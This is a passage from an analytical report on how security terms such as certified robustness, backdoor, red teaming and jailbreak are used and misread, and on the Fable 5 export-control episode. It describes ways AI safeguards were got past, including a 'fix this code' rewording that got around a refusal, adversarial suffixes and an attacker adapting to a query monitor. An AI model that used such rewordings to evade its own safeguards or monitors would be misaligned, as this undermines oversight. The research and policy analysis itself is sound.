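The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used this rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified regions. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, the exact radius is the distance to the boundary. They moved an image towards the boundary by that distance, then tried thousands of nearby points that differed only in the last few digits.

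One image of a handwritten 1, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925. A slightly smaller change, of size 333.6087764918924, made the classifier read it as a 0.

The attack succeeded up to 23.24% of the time against linear classifiers for pairs of digits. The researchers measured the size of each change with ordinary software, which also rounds. When they used a measurement that could not underestimate the change, the highest success rate was 0.16%, so most of the apparent violations may have been measurement errors. They used only the ordinary measurement for neural networks, where two certifiers wrongly approved 2.6% and 15.8% of the altered images.

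They also report a success rate of 21.11% against randomized smoothing. This figure is easy to misread because it comes from a test with a very high noise level and only 100 noisy copies per image, whereas Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000. With 10,000 copies the rate was 4.79%, and at the lowest noise level it was 0.05%. These rates don't separate rounding errors from ordinary sampling errors.

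An attacker gains almost nothing from a violation in the thirteenth decimal place, because a change slightly outside the certified region would work just as well. But a guarantee has to hold in every case, and rounding errors are not always so small. Jin and colleagues constructed an example where the error reached about 1,000, and showed that subtracting 0.1 from every radius would not make the certificates safe. Their remedy is to compute a lower and an upper limit for every number (interval arithmetic) and report the lower limit of the radius. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. At the time, they knew of no certified system in actual use.

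A programming mistake can do much more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. Under some conditions the program calculated a constant that was far too small, so it certified distances that were far too large. The paper reports adversarial examples for 8,682 test points that the program had certified as robust at a distance of 1.58.

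Someone could exploit such a bug by publishing a model designed to trigger it. Users who ran the certifier would then trust the model more than users who skipped the check. The remedy in the 2025 paper is to prove that the certifier's code is correct. Product certification differs in that the laboratory examines the product's code at the higher grades of the Common Criteria.

### The case for distance

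Klas Leino also co-wrote *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, which defends this research and favours certifiers based on Lipschitz constants. The bug doesn't refute the paper's argument, because the mistake was in a program, not a theorem.

Mangal and colleagues concede at the start that real attackers don't limit themselves to small changes to an input, and that few companies use certified defences. They also concede that the usual assumptions can overstate what an attacker can do. An attacker may be able to put a sticker on a sign but can't adjust every pixel that a car's camera records.

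Researchers who work on certified robustness still think distance is the right place to start. A classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise probably doesn't rely on the features people use, so it would be odd to trust it with larger changes. Researchers can also extend the methods to rotations, for example, by limiting the angle instead of the change to each pixel.

They also argue that researchers can't replace the distance with a test of whether two inputs mean the same to a person. Nobody can define that formally, and a second model trained to judge it would only give the attacker two models to fool. A distance is crude, but it lets researchers prove results that cover attacks nobody has invented yet. Attackers have broken many defences that had no such proof.

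Mangal and colleagues argue that certification doesn't have to make a model less accurate. If images of different classes are always at least $2\epsilon$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon$ exists. A radius of 1.16 requires a gap of 2.33, which is small compared with the distance of 25.9 between a picture and the same picture shifted by one pixel. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a classifier. So far, certification has reduced accuracy in practice. For example, Lecuyer and colleagues' defence lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by 8.5 percentage points.

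Certified accuracy lets a company make a promise that no attack test can support. If an attacker altered every image by up to 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' classifier would still get about 37% of them right, provided the images came from the same source as the test set. Few customers would want a product that might be wrong 63% of the time. A company could instead act only on certified predictions and send the rest to human reviewers, but an attacker could then alter many images just enough to make certification fail. This would flood the reviewers with images, much as the red team in the wargame planned to flood the drone operator with alerts.

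Mangal and colleagues make a good case for continuing the research, and Cullen and colleagues make a good case in their position paper against presenting its results as security. These positions are compatible. A certificate that states its distance, its radius and the share of inputs it covers would give both groups most of what they ask for.

### Certificates for language models

Randomized smoothing certifies which of several classes is the most common answer, but a language model writes text, so there is no fixed list of answers to count. The method could still apply to a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. In 2023 Mangal and colleagues also pointed out that attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, has no Lipschitz constant in its usual form, so the fastest certifiers can't handle it. They hoped new designs would solve this. Two years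 later, Cullen and colleagues found that most research on certificates still concerned classifiers and $\ell_2$ distance.

Text also needs a different measure of distance. One option is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one text into another. Suppose a filter is certified to keep the same label after any three word changes. This would stop an attacker from disguising a harmful request with a couple of misspellings, but it would not cover the same request rewritten as a poem, or with 20 words of gibberish added to the end, as researchers have done to jailbreak ChatGPT. As with the stop sign, the certificate could also be valid when the label is wrong.

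A proof need not depend on distance if it concerns what the software around the model may do. The boundary in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, the 2026 paper from the first section, guarantees that planted text cannot authorise an action, however many words the attacker changes. The guarantee covers only actions, so a user who asks the model to summarise a web page has no proof that the summary is true.

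## What practitioners and peer reviewers take the terms to mean

Cullen and colleagues could only predict how readers would interpret the word "guaranteed". Other researchers have questioned people who build models, download them or share data with organisations that analyse it. Three of their studies are relevant to wording, but none included questions about red teaming, jailbreaks or certified robustness.

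### Fifteen interviews

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at small European companies. Most knew machine learning well. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on the subject, and the group averaged 6.6 out of 8 on a quiz where guessing would have scored 2.7. Each participant described a project, drew its parts and marked possible threats. The interviewers then gave them short descriptions of several attacks and asked which ones mattered to the project.

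One participant read a description of how an attacker who tampers with training might install a backdoor, with the example of a classifier that labels any picture containing a smiley as a cat. Thinking aloud, the participant concluded that the only way to get a backdoor into the company's models was through "wicked" Python modules, which are ready-made pieces of code. Bieringer and colleagues blame the word "backdoor" for this, and they are probably right, since the participant still thought of the older meaning just after reading an example of the newer one.

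Another participant said that membership inference would be possible "only if you break in" and log in to the company's computer, but the attacker only needs to query the model. "Membership inference" had no older meaning in computer security that could explain this mistake. Someone else, while discussing inputs that fool a model, began talking about which keys the company used. Yet another participant thought that someone would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison a model. People may fall back on the kinds of security they already know, whatever the attack is called.

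However, one participant who reported no security training correctly explained that somebody could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and build a copy of its model. Bieringer and colleagues also concluded that participants distinguished attacks on models from ordinary security breaches. Eleven people mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but the two topics came up together only twice.

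Everyone in the study got the same descriptions, so it can't show whether "hidden trigger" would have worked better than "backdoor". It also can't show how common the misreading is, because even if the 15 had been a random sample, one case among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no significant difference. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons in the analysis. Concern about an attack also doesn't show that a person knows what its name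 means.

### "Safe mode"

The participant who worried about Python modules had reason to, because opening a downloaded model can run code hidden in the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines settings meant to prevent this, including `safe_mode` in Keras, a popular tool for building models, and `weights_only` in its rival PyTorch. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, in Keras and another tool, that let a malicious file run any code. These included the first officially recorded flaws in Keras's safe mode.

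They also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. The participants saw four short scripts and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be using each one to load a shared model.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about the file running arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
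| `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that security wording shapes how safe people feel. The Keras figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because the setting changes what the program does as well as what the user reads. Safe mode blocks one well-known danger, so people had some reason to feel better with it on. Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists in the survey still worried, compared with four of the other 44 participants. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the wording by showing half the participants the same setting under a plain name, such as `block_custom_code`.

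PyTorch's `weights_only` setting has a plainer name and made less difference. The name may explain this, but participants may also have seen a risk in having to get the model's code from somewhere else, as the setting requires. Digregorio and colleagues mention both explanations.

They say less about the two rows with the settings off. In both cases a malicious file can run any code, yet 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. Although the word "safe" gave people too much confidence in another script, seeing it switched off may have alerted them to a real danger that "weights only" did not bring to mind.

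The researchers also uploaded their malicious files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, with its permission. The site marked two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that type of file. Even with those scanners, the site could have accurately labeled the files "not checked". Of the 53 people surveyed, 39 said that a site with scanners would make them more comfortable.

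### Six ways to describe differential privacy

Only one of the three studies randomly assigned participants different wordings. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and condensed them into six typical ones. The study then asked 1,208 Americans on Amazon's crowdworking site to imagine that someone wanted their salary or medical records for research. Some participants read one of the six descriptions, and a control group read nothing about privacy protection. Everyone then said which leaks they thought were possible.

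The table shows odds ratios for believing that the data was safe from three kinds of leak, compared with the control group. An odds ratio of 2.58 would raise a belief held by 20% of people to about 39%. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What the description said | Hackers | Police with a court order | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the "gold standard" | **1.94** | 1.10 | 1.68 |
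| It adds statistical noise | **1.96** | 1.21 | **2.22** |
| Analysts learn without compromising anyone's privacy | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.69 |
| Apple and Uber use it | **1.86** | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| People incur almost no risk by joining | **2.58** | **1.86** | **2.27** |
| A technical definition | 1.56 | 1.02 | **1.90** |

Whether these beliefs were correct depends on where the noise is added, which none of the descriptions mentioned. In the "local" form of differential privacy, which Apple uses, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so a hacker who gets into the company's database finds only noisy data. In the "central" form, which the US Census Bureau uses, the organisation holds the exact records and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, so a hacker could steal the exact records. The same description could therefore mislead people about one system but not another.

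The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions almost certainly caused the differences. Across all six kinds of leak, 18 of 36 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. But the control group hadn't heard of any protection, so part of each effect may come from learning that some protection existed. The differences between the descriptions are less certain. For police access, the 95% intervals for "almost no risk" (1.15 to 3.05) and "Apple and Uber" (0.61 to 1.76) overlap. All six descriptions used the name "differential privacy", so the study tested explanations of the term rather than the term itself.

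None of the descriptions significantly changed people's willingness to share their data. This is surprising because, in a separate survey by the same researchers, people who cared about hackers had about three times the odds of sharing when told there was no risk of a hack. Cummings and colleagues suspect that most participants read a description that didn't address the leak they cared about. Whatever the reason, a description could give people a false belief without changing what they said they would do.

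### Security claims without a plausible attacker

Peer reviewers know much more than most users and decide which claims appear in journals and at conferences, but they can still let through two different faults. Suppose a paper calls a classifier "robust" because it gets 60% of images right under attack. If a stronger attack would bring that down to 5%, the testing was too weak, and renaming the result, as McDermott suggested for UNDERSTAND, would not correct the number. Alternatively, the 60% might be right for an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly, while readers assume that it covers any attacker. A plainer name would correct that assumption, whereas testing with a better attack would not.

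*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mostly criticises the second fault. It found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker gets a randomly chosen image and may change it by only a small distance. Many of the papers justified this work by its importance for security, and one called such changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make invisible changes, but could not find one.

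The usual example was a stop sign that someone alters slightly to fool self-driving cars. An attacker who wanted a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original for them to resemble. An attacker might also submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, and many defences made this attack easier by making classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

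Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the usual rules. When they changed only the background, by as much as they liked, the classifier got every image wrong, although a person could still read the digits. The defence's designers had only tried to protect against small changes, so the failure was not a sign of poor testing. But a reader who took "robust" to mean that the classifier could recognise any legible digit would have been wrong.

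Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the paper and explained why in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of errors an attacker could find matters less than how easily the attacker can find and repeat them. A defence that reduces ordinary accuracy can therefore be worthwhile if attacks are common enough. One defended model broke even when attackers of the assumed kind were present 7.1% of the time. He also thought that research on small changes was useful basic science. He and two colleagues had originally proposed the problem as an easily evaluated toy version, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 they didn't seem to.

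Gilmer and colleagues show that authors claimed more relevance to security than they could support. It is harder to tell whether reviewers believed these claims, because a reviewer who wanted progress on the toy problem could have accepted a paper and ignored the sentence about security in its introduction.

### Defences that later failed

The first fault, weak testing, was also common. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of them with Anish Athalye, had shown that 18 earlier defences were less robust than their designers reported. The paper with Athalye, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), dealt with gradient masking, where a defence scrambles the information that standard attacks follow. It showed that most proposed defences relied on gradient masking without their designers realising it, as Eykholt, Ahmed and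 colleagues recall in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024). In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, mostly for language models, and also found them less robust than reported.

Researchers choose which defences to attack, so these numbers don't measure the failure rate for the whole field. If the 12 had been a random sample, their failure would imply with 95% confidence that at least 78% of such defences would fail. But researchers may prefer targets that look weak, or famous ones that look strong, so the true share could be lower or higher. Some of the 18 may also not have passed peer review.

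Reviewers could have caught some of these mistakes without running an attack. An attacker who knows everything about a model can always ignore that knowledge, so a defence can't really do better against this attacker than against one who knows less. If a paper reports that it does, the stronger attack probably wasn't run properly. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and found worrying examples in several papers.

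The wording in these cases made the damage worse but did not cause it. "Robust" implied that other attacks would fail too, whereas "survived the attack we tried" would still have been accurate after someone else broke the classifier.

### When reviewers suspect too much

Eykholt and colleagues, at IBM and Stony Brook University, think this history has made reviewers too suspicious. They describe two defence papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected in 2020. One reviewer dismissed the first defence as "merely a clever version of gradient masking" that was just harder to design attacks against. A reviewer of the second paper said its defence should be tested against adaptive attackers. Its developers replied that they had already done this and asked how to design a stronger test, but nobody answered. Eykholt and colleagues have no connection with either paper and take no position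 on whether the defences worked.

In both cases, reviewers used a technical term as a verdict, though two cases can't show how often this happens. The first paper's reviewer didn't describe an attack that would get around the masking, so the objection was the kind of unfalsifiable claim that Herley criticised. But so many earlier defences had failed that a reviewer had good reason to doubt a new one even without an attack in mind.

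The meaning of "adaptive attacker" may also have widened. Eykholt and colleagues say that researchers now let an attacker who knows the defence also query the model without limit, and don't let the defender react. A bank that follows Kerckhoffs's rule assumes that thieves know how its login page works, but it can still lock an account after several wrong passwords.

Eykholt and colleagues tested this idea on a small image classifier by adding a monitor to detect suspicious series of queries. The monitor caught one standard attack in 93 of 100 trials, and the attack succeeded in the other 7. An attacker who adapted to the monitor could succeed almost every time, but had to send more queries and guess one of the monitor's settings. A reviewer might fairly call that defence broken. The researchers reply that slowing an attacker down is useful because it gives the people running the system time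 to respond.

Eykholt and colleagues also argue that reviewers are too easy on papers about attacks. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's records and hides this from a program that flags unusual access. The paper assumed that the employee had full access to the program's inner workings, which is unlikely for a nurse or doctor. In a weaker version of the attack, the employee had to know of about 30% of a week's requests for records, or nearly 25,000 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140, plus any requests by colleagues that the doctor noticed. The paper presented the attack as realistic, so by their account it had the same fault that Gilmer and colleagues found in papers on defences.

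### Counting attacks and defences

Eykholt and colleagues found that two leading security conferences accepted 21 papers in 2023 on attacks that fool models with altered inputs, and four on defences. Researchers may have submitted about five times as many papers on attacks, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewers were biased.

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited by 16 review papers on AI security and counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was much greater at security conferences and journals than at AI ones.

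| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack | Defence | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

ICLR reviewers rejected the two defences, but the cited defence papers at ICLR slightly outnumbered the attack papers, so the conference was not generally closed to defences.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers. One review, about a type of attack on models that the attacker can only query, cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Without it, the totals are nearly even, at 615 and 558. Leaving out the review of certified robustness instead gives 768 and 401. Zhang acknowledges that the figures reflect how reviews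 portray the field, not its whole output.

Tools that stop facial recognition systems from identifying people count as attacks in Zhang's data, because they work by defeating a model. Someone who uses one to avoid surveillance would call it a defence. Membership inference is similarly called an "attack" even when researchers use it to check whether a model protects the people in its training data.

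Like Eykholt and colleagues, Zhang thinks the field holds defences to a higher standard than attacks. This is partly a matter of logic, because one success proves that an attack is possible, whereas a defence has to work against every attack within its threat model. A paper can reduce the number of attacks its defence must stop by stating a narrower threat model, provided reviewers accept the attacker it describes as realistic.

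### What 72 published papers left out

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reviewers are not too strict in general, because many obvious faults reach publication. It examined all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some tested the security of language models, and others used the models for jobs such as finding flaws in software. Two researchers checked each paper for nine faults in its data, testing or reporting. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults that were present or likely.

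A fault on this list doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusion false. The most common fault was failing to say exactly which version of a model the researchers had used. It affected 62 of the 72 papers at least in part, and none of them discussed it. In 47 papers, training probably or certainly used test data or other information the model wouldn't have in practice.

Most of these faults have nothing to do with borrowed security terms. If a model has already seen the answers to a test, its score will be too high whatever the researchers call the test. Two of the faults do involve wording, but not security terms. One is overgeneralizing. In 34 papers, researchers tested certain models and drew conclusions about other models or about language models in general. The other is using a product name that seems to refer to one model when it covers several. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 1,000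 attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the attack success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. A paper that reported either figure for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could mislead someone using the other version, even if it defined "attack" and "success" perfectly.

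## How laws and regulators use the terms

Practitioners and reviewers rarely write down what they take a term to mean, but laws and official guidance often define it, so readers can compare the official meaning with what the technique establishes. The comparison shows where a text leaves room for a mistake. Proving that an official made one would also require a record that the official believed something false about a test or an attack, and that the term helped cause the belief. Among the cases below, only the American action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 comes close to having such a record.

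### Red teaming in American and European texts

The US government defined a red team long before it defined AI red teaming. Its glossary for national security systems, CNSSI 4009, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's defences. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers would usually use adversarial methods, but the flaws they looked for could include discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". A chatbot that gives women worse loan advice than it gives men has such a flaw even if nobody attacks it. The order's definition is much closer to what contestants had done at DEF CON two months earlier than to the glossary's definition.

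Developers of the most powerful models had to report their red-team results to the government. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, this covered any tests they had run for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or with finding and exploiting software flaws. A short list of failures might therefore have meant either that the model was safe or that the company had tested little.

An official who read the whole order was unlikely to mistake these results for those of a test of the company's network, because the order required the company to report separately how it protected its training process and its model weights from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

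While the order was still in force, CISA published its narrower definition, which counts only evaluation by third parties. A company that used only its own staff to test a model could therefore correctly report that it had red-teamed the model under the order's definition, but not under CISA's.

CISA's definition is also broad in a different way, since it covers both safety and security and mentions no adversary. The agency argues that ordinary software has always had safety risks, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s because its software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order. No attacker was involved, but outsiders who checked a similar machine containing AI for this fault would be red-teaming it by CISA's definition.

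CISA understood the difference between security and safety. A footnote in its post gives NIST's definitions, in which security is resistance to "intentional, unauthorized act(s)" meant to cause harm, and safety means that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. But later in the post, CISA lists red teaming among its existing security services and says that those services now cover AI systems too. There the term presumably has its older meaning. A hospital that asked CISA for "red teaming" would have to say whether it wanted someone to test its diagnostic model's answers or to break into the computers that run the model.

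The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids the term "red teaming". Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act never defines adversarial testing, though an annex gives red teaming as an example. The testing requirement applies to the model, the narrow focus that Sinha and colleagues criticised, but the same article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

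A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can comply. It lists red-teaming as one of several evaluation methods, along with benchmarks and studies of whether the model helps people do a dangerous task better. To protect the model itself, a company must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including insiders. This is close to the first question in a threat model. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable attack success rate.

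State laws give companies more choice of method. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model, including any role outside evaluators played. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, which Lin and colleagues would call a security failure. A jailbreak does not qualify unless serious harm follows.

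New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report such incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 summary in The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but a clean audit does not show that those tests would have found the weaknesses a determined attacker could exploit.

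Three federal bills would go further. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. An official would then have to decide what a passed evaluation showed, which could vary widely. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen clean prompts supports a statement about ordinary use, but no failure rate can be inferred from 3,000 failed attacks by experts.

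| Text | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports of red-team results | Revoked |
| CISA's definition | Evaluation by third parties | Guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing of the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Evaluations, and a named set of attackers for model security | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | In force |
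| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits, among other duties | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Three federal bills | Government evaluations | Not law |

None of these texts treats a passed red-team test as proof that a model is secure, and none shows that an official believed this. People who see only the phrase "red-team testing" in a published summary could more easily misunderstand it, because its definitions differ so much.

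### The Copyright Office looks past "jailbreak"

Phone jailbreaking has a legal meaning in the United States because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the software on a phone. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Register considered a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. Supporters of the request said this research could involve getting past a provider's restrictions.

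The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examines three kinds of restriction, starting with user accounts. A login system is a clear example of an access control, and the Register warned that hacking one, "e.g., through backdoor attacks", could break the law. "Backdoor" has its older meaning here. But the researchers had described milder conduct, such as opening a new account after the provider suspended the old one. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention.

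The second restriction is a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given time. A user has to supply something, such as a password, to get past an access control, but a rate limit only requires the user to send requests more slowly. Some researchers programmed longer and longer pauses between requests. The Register thought this was closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, especially as OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it.

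Jailbreaks defeat the third restriction, guardrails. The Register sorted these into filters outside the model, hidden instructions that the provider adds to a user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to write objectionable text. Under the statute, a measure controls access if people ordinarily need to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Guardrails don't work this way because the user already has access, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters without any such information, process or treatment.

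The Register doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent guardrails, even if they did control access. Phone jailbreaking gives someone access to the operating system, whereas a jailbreak prompt is text that the system processes like any other text. The prompt may defeat the guardrail's purpose, but the evidence did not show that it removed, disabled or bypassed the guardrail as a technical measure.

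The hardest case was an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that researchers add to a request to make the model comply. The Register called this the example closest to traditional circumvention, but thought it might impair the model's training no more than a cleverly worded request, or even an innocent one that happens to produce a forbidden answer. A security specialist would see the suffix and the innocent request as very different, because only the suffix involves an attacker. But the copyright question depended on what happened to the access control, whatever the user intended.

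One of the Register's supporting arguments is weaker. In a footnote, the Register notes that guardrails make mistakes. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when no one was attacking them, and in another, an Nvidia tool blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. The Register inferred that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts was ill-defined. But a control that fails often can still count as one, since American courts have applied section 1201 to DVD encryption, which was notoriously easy to break. The stronger argument is that a guardrail doesn't require a key.

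The Register recommended against the exemption, mainly because section 1201 did not seem to forbid what the researchers were doing. They had also failed to show that fear of this law, rather than the restrictions themselves, had held anyone back. One researcher, for example, was banned twice by the image generator Midjourney, opened two more accounts and finished the study. The Register stressed that the finding was not an approval of breaking a provider's terms, so a provider can still suspend a researcher's account.

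The same document recommends renewing the exemptions for jailbreaking phones, tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, but does not add chatbots to that list. The Register compared jailbreaking a chatbot with jailbreaking a device and found the two "not analogous". This is good evidence that a shared name need not mislead officials who have time to collect comments, hold hearings and ask what the technique does. The finding does not settle whether a chatbot jailbreak is a security failure, since a guardrail can matter a great deal to a company without controlling access to a copyrighted work.

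### "Fix this code"

In June 2026 other American officials had to respond to a jailbreak within days. On June 9 Anthropic had released two models that shared an underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

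Kahn (2026) describes the method in *'Fix this code.' The three little words behind the U.S. government decision*, drawing on an account by Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned the patches into scripts for testing them. The model had to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws.

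Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Mythos was unusual because it could find several flaws and combine them into a whole attack without help. By both accounts, the Amazon method did not unlock this ability.

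Whether this was a jailbreak depends on the definition. The model refused a request, then gave much the same information when someone reworded it, which fits the formal definition by Xu and colleagues if the original request was harmful. Moussouris thought the request was not harmful. She wrote that repairing flaws and testing the repairs, which defenders need from such a model, "is not a guardrail bypass."

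Anthropic's explanation broadens the term "jailbreak" further. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to lower the chance of missing a dangerous one. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets the model to answer a request blocked by this margin has jailbroken it but probably obtained nothing dangerous. The number of reported jailbreaks could therefore rise simply because a company made its model stricter, since blocking more harmless requests creates more opportunities for jailbreaks.

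According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), the report reached the government partly by chance. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. On June 12 the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls.

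The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Officials gave little public explanation for the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and the government had described the jailbreak only verbally, so the company had to say what it believed the reason was. It called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and the order a "misunderstanding".

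The reported demand to fix the jailbreak would have made sense for a phone, where repairing the faulty code removes the flaw. Fable 5 was harder to fix because the forbidden request and the useful one were almost the same. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying to do so would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is roughly the drawback the paper had predicted.

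A rate of 99% would not keep out a persistent user, but Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That lack of detail may matter more than the rate.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns before lifting them. Anthropic says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, officials had ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model whose original safeguards the government's own specialists later rated highly.

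There are reasons to suspect that the word "jailbreak" misled the officials. They acted within a day of Jassy's call to Bessent. Anthropic had also repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, so an official who heard that someone had jailbroken Fable 5 might easily have concluded, wrongly, that anyone could now use the full abilities of Mythos. At least one news report encouraged a similar mistake. The BBC story *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* (Sekulich, 2026) explained jailbreaking as getting past restrictions "designed to protect a cyber network", and said this could let hackers reach sensitive information, but nobody had entered a network.

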